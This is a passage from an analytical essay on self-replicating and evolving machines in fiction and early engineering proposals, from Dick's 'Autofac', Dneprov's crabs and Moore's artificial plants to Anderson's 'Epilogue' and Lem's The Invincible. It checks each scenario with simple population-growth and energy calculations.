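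An earlier book does connect competition for materials with departure into space. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), which Taylor and Dorin discuss at length, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined hollow globes, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people, that build more globes from asteroids. As the globes multiply, they compete for sunlight and matter until the pressure drives one colony out of the solar system. They also grow different from one another, depending on their construction and inhabitants, so they come closer than Dick's factories to meeting the conditions for selection, although the people living in them decide when to leave.

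### Dick and von Neumann

The factories gather their own materials and make copies of themselves, which raises the question of whether Dick had heard of von Neumann's automaton. Kemeny's *Man Viewed as a Machine*, which took the idea to a wide public, can't have inspired the story as Dick first submitted it, because it came out in April 1955 and his agent had received the manuscript on 11 October 1954. It is slightly less certain that it had no influence on the printed text. Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, habitually altered stories, and Dick complained about his changes to this one, though there is no sign that they included the seeds.

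The remaining possible source is von Neumann's own lectures and papers. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, Freitas and Merkle (2004) infer that Dick had "probably" read von Neumann's work on self-replication because he had written about von Neumann's game theory, the mathematics of conflict and strategy. But they cite a 1987 critical study of Dick for his interest in game theory, and nothing by Dick himself. They also say that only a few specialists knew about the automaton before Kemeny's article. Game theory was far better known, so an interest in it is weak evidence that Dick had read the work on self-replication.

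*I'm Sterile—but My Robot's Not* (Srinivasan, 2001), a Stanford student essay, argues that the autofacs meet von Neumann's requirements for a machine that can build others, reproduce and evolve. It notes that parts of von Neumann's theory were in print early enough for Dick to have read them. It also interprets the tungsten plot as applied game theory and the Institute of Applied Cybernetics as an allusion to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics.

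The story probably does allude to cybernetics, but this points to Wiener rather than von Neumann. The tungsten plot requires only the old idea of setting two enemies against each other. As for evolution, Srinivasan says that the seeds build improved factories, but Dick describes a replica. The story also lacks the most distinctive part of von Neumann's design, a tape that the machine both follows and copies. The autofacs have instruction tapes, some of which O'Neill once stole, but Dick never says that a factory copies them into its seeds.

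Dick could also have found the idea of self-replicating machines without von Neumann. A. E. van Vogt's "M 33 in Andromeda" (1943), which Taylor and Dorin include in their survey, features a torpedo-making machine that reproduces itself. Dick had already written about factories that design weapons, and plants offered a familiar example of spreading by seed. In 1976 he said he had been wondering whether fully automated factories might show the survival instinct of living things "and perhaps develop similar solutions". This suggests he started from biology, though he was recalling a story more than twenty years old. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* (2013) calls von Neumann's influence possible, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

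Freitas and Merkle also suggest that "from today's more informed perspective" the seeds might be self-replicating nanorobots, robots built from molecule-sized parts. This is a later reading, since Dick wrote the story five years before the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on building things atom by atom, and decades before nanorobots became a familiar idea. O'Neill can see the metal bits moving with his naked eye, although he would need a microscope to study them. A machine half a millimetre (500,000 nanometres) long would fit that description.

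The nanorobot reading also changes what reproduces. Dick's bits of metal build a factory, and the story never shows them copying themselves the way the tiny machines in gray goo do. They are more like the cells of a plant embryo, except that they come packed in a pellet with tools.

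## Evolution by copying error in Dneprov's crabs and Anderson's sea rafts

Evolution starts from faulty copies in two stories of the period, whereas Dick never shows a factory in "Autofac" making a faulty copy of itself. In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island", published in Russian in 1958 and in English ten years later, an engineer tries to evolve a better weapon in about three weeks. Dneprov (1919–1975) was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press (2018). In "Epilogue" (1962), by the American writer Poul Anderson, some abandoned mining machines evolve over three billion years.

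### One crab and seven crates of metal

The opening, which Biblioklept reprinted in *Read “Crabs on the Island,” sixties Soviet sci-fi by Anatoly Dneprov* (2019), takes place on an equatorial island at most two miles across. A schooner leaves the engineer Cookling there for twenty days with Bud, his reluctant assistant and the story's narrator. They have ten crates, seven of them full of iron, copper and zinc ingots. For three days they wheel the metal around the island in a barrow, leaving some heaps with all three metals and others with only one. Bud also buries some of the ingots.

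The last crate holds a metal crab that weighs no more than ten pounds. It has six claws, four tentacles tucked into a mouth, and a small mirror on its back that turns towards the sun. When Bud's shadow falls on the crab, it walks back into the light. Cookling says they have come "to test Darwin's theory", and Bud, who has caught him lying before, doesn't believe him.

The crab finds some of the metal, processes it and builds another crab much like itself, as Schlock Value recounts in *"Crabs Take Over the Island" by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021). Bud wakes to find two of them, and Cookling tells him that the second one "was born during the night". The crabs keep multiplying, but the copies are slightly imperfect. Once they use up the loose metal, a crab can get more only by taking another crab apart. The later crabs are much larger than the first, and one of them kills Cookling.

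The schedule is about right for using up the metal. If each of the seven crates holds 500 pounds, there is enough for 350 ten-pound crabs. If every crab builds one copy a day, the metal runs out during the ninth day. Very little evolution could happen in that time. A variant with a 10% advantage would go from 1% of the population to about 2.3% in nine cycles.

Selection becomes much stronger once the crabs start dismantling each other, because the losers leave no more copies and the winners get their metal. If one kind of crab leaves twice as many surviving copies as the rest, it can grow from 1% of the population to more than half in seven cycles. But 1% of 350 crabs is only three or four machines, and a few unlucky fights could wipe them out.

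The increase in size also makes sense. A crab's mirror collects light in proportion to its area, but the energy needed to build a copy rises with the copy's weight. A crab twice as long, wide and high collects four times as much light but weighs eight times as much, so it takes twice as long to copy itself. If a small crab needs one day, it becomes 1,024 crabs in ten days, while the big one becomes 32. Small crabs should therefore do better as long as there are ingots lying about. Once the only metal left is in other crabs, fast copying helps much less, and an eighty-pound crab can take apart a ten-pound one.

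But bigger crabs mean fewer crabs. The metal in 350 small ones would make only 43 big ones, even if none went to waste. With each increase in size, luck matters more and there are fewer new copies in which a useful error could appear. If this continued, only one giant crab would remain, with nothing left to take apart.

### Why winning metal isn't the same as being a good weapon

Cookling wants selection to improve the crab as a weapon. A machine that turns metal into more machines has military appeal because an army's tanks and guns are made of metal. But a useful crab would have to reach the enemy's equipment, survive the people defending it, leave its owner's equipment alone, and multiply quickly enough that the enemy couldn't destroy every copy.

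On the island, a crab leaves more copies if it takes metal from other crabs. This overlaps with what Cookling wants, because a crab that can strip metal from something that fights back is more dangerous than one that collects ingots. His other requirements either don't affect how many copies a crab leaves or reduce the number. No soldiers shoot at the crabs, so selection doesn't favour any defence against gunfire. The equatorial sun is reliable, so a crab that would stop working under cloud is at no disadvantage. And the large, slow-copying crabs that win the fights would be easier for an army to find and count than a thousand small ones.

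The crabs' inability to tell friend from enemy is the most serious problem. If Cookling had built the first crab to refuse metal from certain owners, selection would tend to remove that restriction, because any copying error that disabled it would give a crab more metal for its copies. On the first day Bud notices that Cookling has a mouthful of false teeth. If they are metal, the crabs would treat him as another source of it. The death of one engineer on a beach also doesn't show that the crabs would work against an army.

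Livestock breeders have run into a similar problem. Suppose a farmer tries to get more eggs from crowded cages by breeding from the hen in each cage that lays more than its cagemates. Some of these hens lay more because they bully the others away from the food. Their daughters inherit the bullying, and a cage full of bullies may lay fewer eggs than the original cages.

The farmer can at least notice the fall in eggs and change the rule. Cookling has much less control. He decides where the metal goes, which affects what the crabs have to be good at (buried ingots, for example, favour crabs that can detect metal and dig), but he doesn't choose which crabs copy themselves. He could have tested a batch of crabs against an old tank, copied the best few and melted down the rest. That would have been slower and required a way to stop the crabs, but it would have selected for something closer to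 the job he had in mind.

### Moore's artificial living plants

Two years before Dneprov's story, the American mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed self-replicators for peaceful use in *Artificial Living Plants* (Moore, 1956). He thought nobody would build von Neumann's machine, because it would be useful only as a demonstration. He suggested a machine that would take its raw materials from air, water and soil and its energy from sunlight. It would refine the materials, make them into parts and assemble the parts into another machine. The owners would harvest the machines for the materials in them, such as magnesium from machines built mostly of it, as people harvest cotton or mahogany.

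Moore wanted to begin at the seashore, where the machine would get magnesium, sodium and several other elements from the sea, nitrogen and oxygen from the air, and silicon and perhaps aluminium and iron from the beach. Later models could live on the surface of the ocean, in deserts or even in Antarctica. He expected chemistry to be the hardest part, because the machine would have to make every material in its own body, including wire, insulation and linings for its smelter. He guessed that the design would take five or ten years and cost $50 million to $75 million if a short list of easily made materials was enough. Otherwise it might take decades and cost hundreds of millions.

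He proposed judging designs by how long a population took to double, after allowing for machines that broke down or were lost in storms. A doubling time of six months or a year would be very good. Since the sunlight a machine collects depends on its area and its building costs depend on its mass, he concluded that the machines should be small, or at least very thin. The same rule favours small crabs in Dneprov's story while the ingots last.

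These machines had an advantage over an ordinary factory because their number would keep doubling, while a factory produces at a constant rate. One machine that doubles every year becomes 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, machines after 30 years. Moore gave the figure as more than a billion and added that people could not let the machines reproduce indefinitely, because they would soon fill the oceans and continents. He also foresaw the machines shading one another from the sun, nations arguing over where they could grow, and damage to wild plants. He thought fresh water would be a better product than gold, because machines that extracted gold from seawater would soon produce so much that it lost most of its value.

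His answer to overgrowth was international control, with assigned areas for production and harvesting. He suggested giving the machines a tendency to migrate "like lemmings" to places where people could easily collect them. He didn't want them to evolve. He thought that scientists didn't yet understand evolution well enough to build it into a machine, and that the ability to mutate would be "a doubtful benefit" anyway, since the machines might take on undesirable characteristics. He thought it safer, "at least at the beginning", for each generation to be an exact copy of the last.

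Exact copying is hard to guarantee over a billion copies. Suppose one copy in a million has an error that its own copies inherit, and the errors don't affect reproduction. After 30 doublings, about 16,000 machines would carry one. Most of these errors would be harmless, and others would stop the machine from working. But the machines also migrate to the harvesters because their instructions tell them to, and a random error can break a behaviour much more easily than create one.

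Harvesting would favour that sort of error, because it removes the machines that come in to be broken up, as their owners intended, and spares the rest. If a billion machines doubled every year and harvesters collected half of them each time, the number would stay the same. But if an error stopped one machine from migrating, its descendants would stay at sea unharvested, and after 30 years there would be more than a billion of them too. Moore didn't discuss this possibility. His controls might still work if people also hunted the strays, but they would have to do so early.

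The physicist Freeman Dyson later raised a different objection, which Freitas and Merkle quote. In 1972 he wrote that machines could collect minerals from the oceans, but that people might prefer to have corals and oysters do it more quietly. Corals and oysters also mutate, so his alternative would not prevent evolution.

### The rafts after three billion years

Anderson's "Epilogue" begins long after the harvesting has stopped. It first appeared in the March 1962 issue of *Analog*, according to the publisher Baen. The magazine's editor was John W. Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution" thirty years earlier. In the story, fifty couples leave Earth in a starship just before a world war, but a faulty engine carries them three billion years into the future instead of to another star. They return to an Earth with no free oxygen or chlorophyll, where the ground looks metallic from orbit.

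In a 2002 collection, Anderson traced the idea to a suggestion by von Neumann in *Scientific American*, according to Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Epilogue* (2013). He had probably mixed up two articles from the magazine. Kemeny's, in 1955, was about von Neumann's machine, and Moore's, a year later, described machines that live at sea and collect minerals. Freitas and Merkle also trace the story to Moore. The mistake would have been easy to make after forty years, particularly since Moore begins by crediting von Neumann.

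In the version that Anderson collected in *Explorations*, the pilot Sam Kuroki remembers "self-reproducing, sun-powered, mineral-collecting sea rafts" and many other machines that could maintain themselves. In a comment on Poul Anderson Appreciation (2024), the novelist S. M. Stirling points out that mutation and adaptation would require full reproductive ability, which a machine that only repairs itself lacks.

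*How Robotic Evolution Began* (2013), on the blog Poul Anderson's Cosmic Environments, summarises how Anderson's sea rafts evolved. Each raft repeatedly collected minerals from seawater and delivered them to a depot on shore, building duplicates of itself along the way from an electronic template of its design. Hard radiation altered the templates, so some duplicates were imperfect, and a few of these had an advantage, such as being able to take metal from other rafts. Over hundreds of millions of years, their descendants moved onto land and became many different kinds of machine.

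A raft that took metal from other rafts would have a very large advantage. A litre of seawater contains about 1.3 grams of magnesium, so a raft that needed a tonne of magnesium would have to process at least 770 cubic metres of water. Another raft would contain a tonne already refined, and perhaps some parts that needed no work.

An even simpler error could have helped the rafts earlier. After the people died, every delivery to a depot wasted metal. If an ordinary raft delivered half of what it collected and a mutant delivered none, the mutant would have twice as much metal for copies. Its descendants could go from 1% of the population to more than half in seven cycles. Anderson's rafts would probably have stopped delivering metal, the job people built them for, long before they evolved anything as complicated as hunting.

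Radiation is a believable source of mutation, but too much of it would have ended the rafts' evolution. Suppose that the best design leaves twice as many copies as any altered version. It can persist only if more than half of its copies are exact, because otherwise errors remove it faster than its advantage restores it. With a template of 100,000 instructions, the limit is about seven errors per million instructions copied. Above this error threshold the rafts could have degenerated, as Taylor suspects Stahl's programs did.

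The ship's biologist, Hugh Darkington, thinks the war's radiation must have faded within a few centuries, so it can't have supplied mutations for three billion years, either. Cosmic rays and worn-out copying equipment would have kept causing errors, though. The later machines also get variety from combining the electromagnetic patterns of two parents. The mother builds a new machine inside her body from the combined pattern, so useful changes from different families can come together in one offspring.

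Anderson's story allows enough time for natural selection. A variant with a 1% advantage needs about 460 cycles to reach half the population. Even at a century per cycle, that would take 46,000 years, so about 65,000 such changes could follow one after another in three billion years. This doesn't prove that the changes would lead to intelligence, but Anderson avoids the impossible speed that makes natural selection a poor explanation for Dick's claws.

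Anderson's land machines live much as plants and animals do. "Accumulators" stand in forests up to fifty feet tall, with metal plates that turn their black sides to the sun. Moving machines, or "motiles", eat them, and other motiles eat those. Some accumulators transmit signals that take control of small motiles and make them walk into a grinder. Anderson tells part of the story from the point of view of Zero, a nine-foot hunter with four arms. Zero prefers motiles to accumulators because their energy is more concentrated and his mate, One, can use whole parts from them almost unchanged in the new machine she is building.

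Hunting has a different result among Anderson's rafts than on Dneprov's island. The crabs can use only the metal that Cookling brought, so once it runs out, each new crab can be built only by destroying old ones. The rafts' descendants include machines that make metal parts from ore and seawater. Hunters can keep eating other machines as long as enough of these collectors survive, just as lions ultimately depend on grass.

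### Tame machines and wild ones

Zero's people keep tame motiles in the lowlands and have altered them over the generations by controlling which ones reproduce. For about a century, some have been trying to breed small assistants for hunters. Because owners control reproduction, a tame motile can lose an ability such as finding its own food and still leave descendants, as long as its owner provides what it needs. The rafts had no owners, so any line that lost the ability to collect energy, find metal or build copies died out.

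Abandonment therefore produces machines that can look after themselves, but the people who abandon them cannot control what else the machines become. Breeding gives people some control but takes constant work. Cookling tries to get the advantages of both. He wants a particular kind of machine, as a breeder does, but lets the interactions among the crabs determine which ones multiply.

When Zero captures Darkington and two other humans, he mistakes their spacesuits for their bodies. They seem very weak for their size, have no grinders for food, and drink from a bottle through a tube. He decides that they can't function by themselves and are most probably domesticated motiles, which their masters have altered even more than his own people have altered theirs.

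## The swarm left by a war of machines in Lem's The Invincible

Lem's novel *The Invincible* came out as a book in 1964, two years after Anderson's "Epilogue", and starts from nearly the same situation. In both, machines outlive their builders and keep evolving for millions of years. Anderson's machines include intelligent hunters that breed livestock, but in Lem's novel the intelligent machines die out, and the most successful survivors are metal "flies", each too simple to do any harm by itself.

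The crew of the Invincible, a heavily armed starship, land on the desert planet Regis III to find out what happened to their sister ship, the Condor. The Condor's crew are dead. Something wiped their memories and left them as helpless as infants, and it soon does the same to men from the Invincible. The captain, Horpach, and his first officer, Rohan, must identify it and decide whether to fight it.

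### Lauda's hypothesis

Dr. Lauda, one of the ship's scientists, gives the explanation, which the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles (2020) summarises in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, her foreword to the novel. Millions of years ago, a spaceship from another planetary system landed on Regis III. Its crew died, but its automata kept working. They fought the planet's native life, and different kinds fought one another. They could manufacture new machines, whose designs changed over the generations.

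In *Cztery katastrofy i dwie ewolucje* ("Four Catastrophes and Two Evolutions"), the Polish scholar Szymon Kukulak (2018) describes the machines that lost the war. Some were giants, which Rohan pictures as "atomic mammoths". Others stayed in one place, lived on sunlight, and grew so large that their steel remains look like ruined cities. They died when they no longer got enough light. The flies survived, along with smaller stationary machines that resemble metal bushes.

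The expedition's evidence includes a layer of metal remains in the ground and the bones of large reptiles, which show that animals once lived on land. The land is now lifeless, but fish live in the ocean, which the machines can't enter. The fish can sense changes in electromagnetic fields, and the scientists suppose that their ancestors acquired this sense during a long struggle with the robots.

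The metal layer is weak evidence by itself. Before the scientists know about the flies, they suspect that an iron meteorite killed everything on land. But an impact wouldn't keep the land empty for millions of years. After mass extinctions on Earth, the survivors spread back into the places where other species had died out. On Regis III something must still be killing whatever comes ashore, and Lauda's hypothesis explains what it is. The fishes' sense is weaker evidence than the empty land, since many fish on Earth can detect electric fields, and no such machines ever lived there. Kukulak thinks Lem borrowed the ability from them.

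Kukulak also notes that the early history of Regis III closely follows Earth's. The planet had dinosaur-like reptiles, a mass extinction and then new kinds of animal, although mammals never appeared. In his essays, Lem doubted that evolution elsewhere would repeat Earth's. Kukulak concludes that Lem copied the background on purpose and saved his inventiveness for the machines.

Lem doesn't explain how the machines pass on their designs. Hayles says that his interest lay elsewhere and that he meets the requirement for evolution only "minimally", by stating that the automata could build themselves with modifications. The omission matters because the method probably changed over time. The first automata may have been able to plan better successors, which would make the early stages of the war partly self-design. A fly can't plan, so later improvements would have to come from copying errors,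 for which there was plenty of time, as there was for Anderson's rafts.

This process is usually called "necroevolution", meaning evolution among things that were never alive, and the term is usually attributed to Lem in this novel. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, wrote of an "inorganic evolution" of mechanisms. Kukulak writes of "dead evolution" and calls the community of machines the "necrosphere", by analogy with a biosphere. The idea is plainly in the novel, but these critics don't settle whether Lem coined "necroevolution". This is harder to check in English because Wendayne Ackerman's 1973 translation was based on a German one, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław*. Bill Johnston later translated the novel directly from Polish.

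### How the flies fight

Alone or in small groups, the flies are harmless and can do only very simple things. When threatened, they form huge clouds that move fast and can climb to the top of the troposphere. The clouds' powerful electromagnetic fields erase people's memories and disrupt machines.

The flies can also combine to think. Kukulak describes a "cloud-brain" that forms for a particular task and then breaks up. He suggests that Lem was imagining a transistor computer that assembles itself. A fly has three projecting parts, like the three terminals of a transistor. One transistor does little more than switch a current on and off, but a few make a logic gate, and enough gates make a computer. If a fly breaks, another can take its place.

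Lem had models for such a creature. Kukulak notes that Lem mentions two in *Summa Technologiae*, his book on the future of technology, which also appeared in 1964. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) has Martians that are clouds of microscopic units with a shared mind, and Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957) is about an intelligent cloud in space. Unlike these clouds, which have lasting minds, Lem's swarm has a mind only when it needs one. Kukulak also names von Neumann and Dick as forerunners. Lem read Dick, but Kukulak doesn't show that Lem knew "Second Variety" or "Autofac" when he wrote the novel.

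Hayles believes that later research on artificial life has confirmed Lem's insight. In computer simulations of fish and birds, each animal responds only to the four or five closest to it, following rules that take a few lines of code, and the group still moves as if it had a plan. This supports the part of the story in which simple flies gather and travel together. The simulations don't show that the flies could work out how to disable an unfamiliar war machine. That requires memory and calculation, so Lem also needs the cloud-brain.

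The magnetic weapon is more plausible against machines than against people. Around 1960, computers commonly kept their working memory in tiny magnetic rings, which a strong outside field could scramble, so a war among such machines could well favour magnetic weapons. But human memory depends on connections between nerve cells, and patients spend half an hour in hospital scanners, in fields of 1.5 or 3 tesla, without losing their memories. It would also be hard for a cloud to produce a field that strong. If the flies were solid iron, fully magnetised and all pointing the same way, and metal filled a thousandth of the cloud's volume, the average field inside would be about 0.002 tesla. Rapidly changing fields can disturb the brain, but doctors who use them hold a coil against the patient's head, and most of the effects are brief.

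Lem needed a reason why flies that had never encountered a human being could disable one. Kukulak's explanation is that the native animals must have had a central nervous system like that of vertebrates on Earth, so a weapon that worked on them also works on the crew.

### When small machines win

Hayles attributes the flies' small size to their energy supply. The automata came to live on sunlight, and evolution favoured small machines because they need less energy. But a smaller machine also collects less sunlight, so being small helps only if the energy a machine needs shrinks faster than the energy it collects.

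Small machines can run on sunlight more easily than large ones of the same proportions because, as with Dneprov's crabs, the power a machine needs grows roughly with its mass, while the sunlight it collects grows only with its area. Suppose a cube-shaped machine is as dense as water, turns sunlight into an average of 20 watts per square metre of its top surface, and needs one watt per kilogram, about what a resting person uses. If its sides are L metres long, it collects 20L² watts and needs 1,000L³. These are equal when L is 0.02 metres, so a machine more than two centimetres across can't collect enough power to keep running.

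If building a copy takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, the surplus also determines how fast the machines can multiply:

| Length of side | Collects | Needs | Time to build one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 0.02 milliwatts | 0.001 milliwatts | 2 months |
| 1 centimetre | 2 milliwatts | 1 milliwatt | 3 years |
| 2 centimetres | 8 milliwatts | 8 milliwatts | never |
| 1 metre | 20 watts | 1,000 watts | never |

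The figures are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The pattern also explains why small machines recover so well from a defeat. If a battle destroys 99% of a population and there is enough metal, the one-millimetre machines recover their old numbers in 13 months and the one-centimetre machines in 21 years. The smallest machines could also keep running after losing nearly 95% of their sunlight, while the one-centimetre machines would fail once they lost half.

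The bushes and "cities" fit this too, if they were not solid cubes. The sunlight a machine collects for its weight depends on its thickness, as Moore realised with his artificial plants, so a wide panel one millimetre thick does as well as a one-millimetre cube. Such a panel would be awkward to carry in a fight, but a stationary machine avoids that problem and also saves energy by not moving. A very large structure still needs thick supports for its panels, so a "city" may have had little energy to spare when the light failed.

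Size also has a lower limit. Some equipment, such as the memory that holds the machine's instructions, needs about the same power however small the rest of the machine is. If that equipment uses 0.001 milliwatts, a cube less than about 0.22 millimetres across can't power it. Copying would then be fastest at about 0.4 millimetres. Selection should therefore stop favouring smaller machines at some point, which agrees with the novel, where the flies are visible.

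The same sums show why selection would remove intelligence. In this example, the power a cube can spare for thinking peaks at about 1.2 milliwatts, when the cube is 1.3 centimetres wide. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 17,000 times as much. At the brain's rate of energy use, 1.2 milliwatts would run about 80 milligrams of brain, far more than a bee has and about a fifth of what a mouse has. A machine that used all this power for thinking would have none left for making copies. A rival that thought less would outbreed it, unless the thinking found enough energy or prevented enough losses to make up for the power it used.

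Stationary machines could support bigger brains by growing wider, but they would have less use for them. The larva of a sea squirt, a small marine animal, uses its simple brain to swim and find a place to settle. Once it has attached itself to a rock, it breaks down much of that brain.

A cloud-brain avoids most of this energy use. A million one-millimetre flies together have a square metre of collecting surface and receive about 20 watts, enough to run one human brain if they did nothing else. If they need the brain for only an hour a month, it uses about a seven-hundredth of the energy it would need to run all the time. Selection on Regis III would therefore remove permanent intelligence from the individual machines, while the swarm could keep the ability to assemble some when attacked.

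All this assumes that the machines run on sunlight. A reactor would free a large machine from the limit, and Rohan's phrase "atomic mammoths" suggests that some had one, but fuel would be a problem. A one-tonne machine that needs a kilowatt would use roughly 0.2 kilograms of natural uranium a year if its reactor burned only the easily split kind. A million of them would use up a supply equal to Earth's known recoverable uranium, about 8 million tonnes, in less than 40,000 years. Fast reactors, the type that Kukulak identifies on the Invincible, can get perhaps sixty times as much energy from the same uranium. The supply would then last about two million years, which still might not cover the time between the Lyrans' landing and the humans' arrival.

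Large machines might also have lived by hunting small ones, as Anderson's hunters do. The one-tonne machine needs about 86 megajoules a day. If its prey hold half a megajoule per kilogram, about as much as a modern battery, it has to drain some 170 kilograms of them a day, or 170 million of the one-millimetre machines. Anderson gives his hunters larger prey with more concentrated energy, and the prey don't gather into a cloud and attack the hunter's brain. Both writers could therefore be right about selection, even though their planets end up with very different machines. Dneprov's crabs, which grow larger as they fight, are different again because they are short of metal.

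*Not Welcome Here* (2023), an essay in *Science Fiction Studies* on *The Invincible* and Lem's later novel *Fiasco*, treats engineering and the range of designs open to evolution as fixed points in both books, and human ideas about mind as narrow and human-centred. The size limit is one such fixed point, because machines of the same shape collect the same sunlight however intelligent they are. The essay also calls Lem decades ahead of his time in recognising postbiological evolution, which is evolution in technology instead of living things. That is too generous if it refers to the basic idea, which Marshall and Anderson both had before him. Lem's more unusual claim is that such evolution might lead away from intelligence.

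Hayles contrasts this result with Earth, where she says the most intelligent species has tended to do best. She lists the disadvantages of human intelligence, including a long childhood and heavy investment in each individual, and says that other qualities might succeed on other planets. But such qualities also succeed on Earth, where bacteria outweigh people by about a thousand to one and have lived for more than three billion years.

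### Why a fly joins the cloud

A fly that stays out of a cloud is safer than one that joins. Suppose each generation fights one battle that kills 10% of the flies that join and none that hide. If hiding is heritable and the two kinds are otherwise equal, hiders grow from 1% to half of the population in 44 generations. Eventually too few flies would join to form a cloud.

Hayles says that the flies are almost identical and easy to replace, so only the swarm as a whole matters for survival. Identical flies would have no hiders among them, but copying errors would keep producing some, and something has to stop them from spreading. Competition between swarms might do this, if swarms with too many hiders lose their territory. Swarms would then have to die out and replace one another fast enough to keep up with the spread of hiding inside each swarm.

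Another possibility is that the metal bushes build the flies, which can't reproduce themselves. Worker bees can die defending the hive because they have few or no offspring of their own, and the queen they protect lays the eggs. In that case, a fly that hid would produce no new flies by surviving, while a bush whose flies defended it would go on making more of them. Kukulak does call the stationary machines the swarm's symbionts, meaning that the two kinds live in partnership, but he doesn't say that one builds the other.

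### An enemy without intentions

The expedition first tries force, sending the Cyclops, an unmanned war machine armed with antimatter, against the cloud. The Cyclops destroys enormous numbers of flies, but the cloud disrupts its controls and it attacks the humans. Kukulak connects the crew's machines with real Cold War weapons. The Cyclops, for instance, can operate in a nuclear war, as the newest tanks of the early 1960s could. He argues that weapons this good tempt their owners to go to war even when war is pointless.

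Retaliating against the flies is pointless because they can't learn the intended lesson. People usually retaliate to punish an enemy or deter the next attack, and deterrence requires an opponent who can foresee the consequences of attacking. The flies don't foresee anything. They respond to threats, so attacking them provokes the behaviour the attack was meant to stop. It also leaves alive the flies that were best at surviving it, and if their advantage is heritable, the next generation will be harder to kill.

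Complete extermination wouldn't have this drawback. To achieve it, Sarner, one of the scientists, proposes exploding thermonuclear bombs in the oceans to cut off the sunlight and kill the stationary machines. The flies would presumably die too if they depend on those machines. But by the earlier figures, one-millimetre flies could survive on their own in very dim light, so the darkness would have to be nearly total. The bombs would also explode in the oceans where the planet's last animals live.

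Four men are missing and almost certainly dead, and Horpach leaves it to Rohan to decide whether to risk another life to make sure. Hayles thinks this scene best shows the difference between the humans and the swarm, in which a broken fly has no value to the others. The risk makes sense only if each person is irreplaceable and the crew can trust that their comrades will look for them.

Rohan goes himself, on foot, wearing a device that hides his brain activity. He walks through ravines full of metal flies and bushes, finds some of the missing men dead, and returns unharmed. His survival fits the idea that the swarm reacts to threats and doesn't hunt people, but it isn't a clean test, because either the device or his calm could have saved him.

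On the way, Rohan comes to find the swarm beautiful and decides to ask that people leave the planet as it is. Jarzębski takes up an observation by another critic, Maciej Szybist, that Lem's characters begin to accept an alien world once they have seen beauty in it. This also happens in *Eden* (1959) and *Solaris* (1961). The observation explains how Rohan changes his mind, but finding the swarm beautiful doesn't prove that it has a right to exist.

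According to Jarzębski, the humans finally recognise that the planet's inhabitants have a right to life. The flies' lack of intentions makes revenge pointless, but it doesn't establish such a right, since people clear minefields, which have no intentions either. In *Eden*, the visitors decide against force because they would have to kill the people they wanted to free, but that reason doesn't apply on Regis III, where there is nobody to free. The practical case for leaving is that the flies can't follow the ship and nobody needs the planet. Rohan goes further when he concludes that "not everything everywhere is for us". Hayles takes this as Lem's own challenge to the way people exploit the Earth.

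A defender of the fish might object that leaving the planet alone means leaving the flies in control of the land. If the flies are alive, the fish and the flies have competing claims. If they aren't, only the inhabitants of the sea have a right to life, and the flies are keeping those creatures' descendants from ever coming ashore. Hayles notes that researchers on artificial life disagree about whether evolving programs and devices are really alive or only simulate life. Rohan's decision doesn't resolve this, but it avoids Sarner's plan, which would endanger both the fish and the flies.

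Kukulak, drawing on a later essay by Jarzębski, says that humans can win by withdrawing from the fight, which the swarm can't do because it never chose to fight. But the crew have somewhere else to go, and Kukulak thinks they would certainly lose if they had to stay and compete with the swarm for the planet.

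## Technology as a second evolution in Lem's Summa Technologiae and Golem XIV

The machines of *The Invincible* start to evolve on their own after their makers die. In *Summa Technologiae*, a work of non-fiction published the same year (1964; English translation by Joanna Zylinska, 2013), Lem argued that technology had been evolving all along, with people taking part. An early chapter, "Two Evolutions", compares the history of machines with the history of life. In later chapters, Lem asks what engineers could gain by borrowing evolution's methods.

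### Coaches, zeppelins and tail fins

Lem opens the comparison by describing how a species rises and declines, and then admits that he has also been describing machines. A new form starts out small and clumsy, and looks like an older one. The first amphibians resembled fish, and the first car resembled a coach with its shaft cut off. Inventors copied the aeroplane from the kite and the radio from the telephone. None of these worked well at first. Early motor vehicles were slower than horses, and early radio sounded no better than a gramophone.

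Once the new form improves, it branches into many types. The car replaced the stagecoach and gave rise to buses, bulldozers, fire engines and tanks. Competing technologies also change in response to each other, as predators and prey do. When helicopters threatened to take over short flights, engineers designed winged aircraft that could take off vertically.

When a newer technology appears, the old form grows enormous before it disappears. Lem's examples are the last zeppelins and the last steam freight locomotives, which he compares to giant dinosaurs. A few descendants survive in niches where competition is weak. After television arrived, radio survived in pocket sets and expensive hi-fi equipment, and Lem thought the last descendant of the car might be a motor lawnmower.

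Lem even finds a counterpart to sexual selection in technology. Car buyers choose chrome that doesn't help a car move, just as peahens choose tails that don't help a peacock fly.

The parallel about size is the weakest. Lem puts the brontosaurus in the Cretaceous period, but it lived in the late Jurassic, and other long-necked giants flourished for some 80 million years after it. Airships had a good reason to be large regardless of aeroplanes, because a bigger one holds more gas per square metre of skin. Zeppelins had been growing since 1900, when they had no serious rival in the air. Lem concedes that another parallel is loose. A harmless insect is safer if it looks like a dangerous one, but a fountain pen gains nothing comparable from having the lines of an aircraft.

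### What engineers can do that evolution can't

An engineer can take a faulty machine out of service and start again. Evolution can't do this, because every change has to be useful to the animals that have it. Engineers can also choose among metals, gases and high temperatures, while life has been limited to watery solutions and a few elements. But one basic kind of cell serves for crocodiles, camomile and people, whereas most tools do one job. Pliers, drills and hammers each reproduce a single movement of the hand.

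The largest difference between technological and biological evolution is that people have aims and theories. Lem grants that inventors long worked much as evolution does, by trying things and dropping the failures. The steam engine came before thermodynamics, and German engineers found the shape of the V-2 rocket by testing models in a wind tunnel. But trial and error can produce a dynamo, he says, not an atomic reactor. Theory lets engineers skip stages that would be useless by themselves. Because people also decide what their machines are for, they, unlike evolution, can be blamed for the results.

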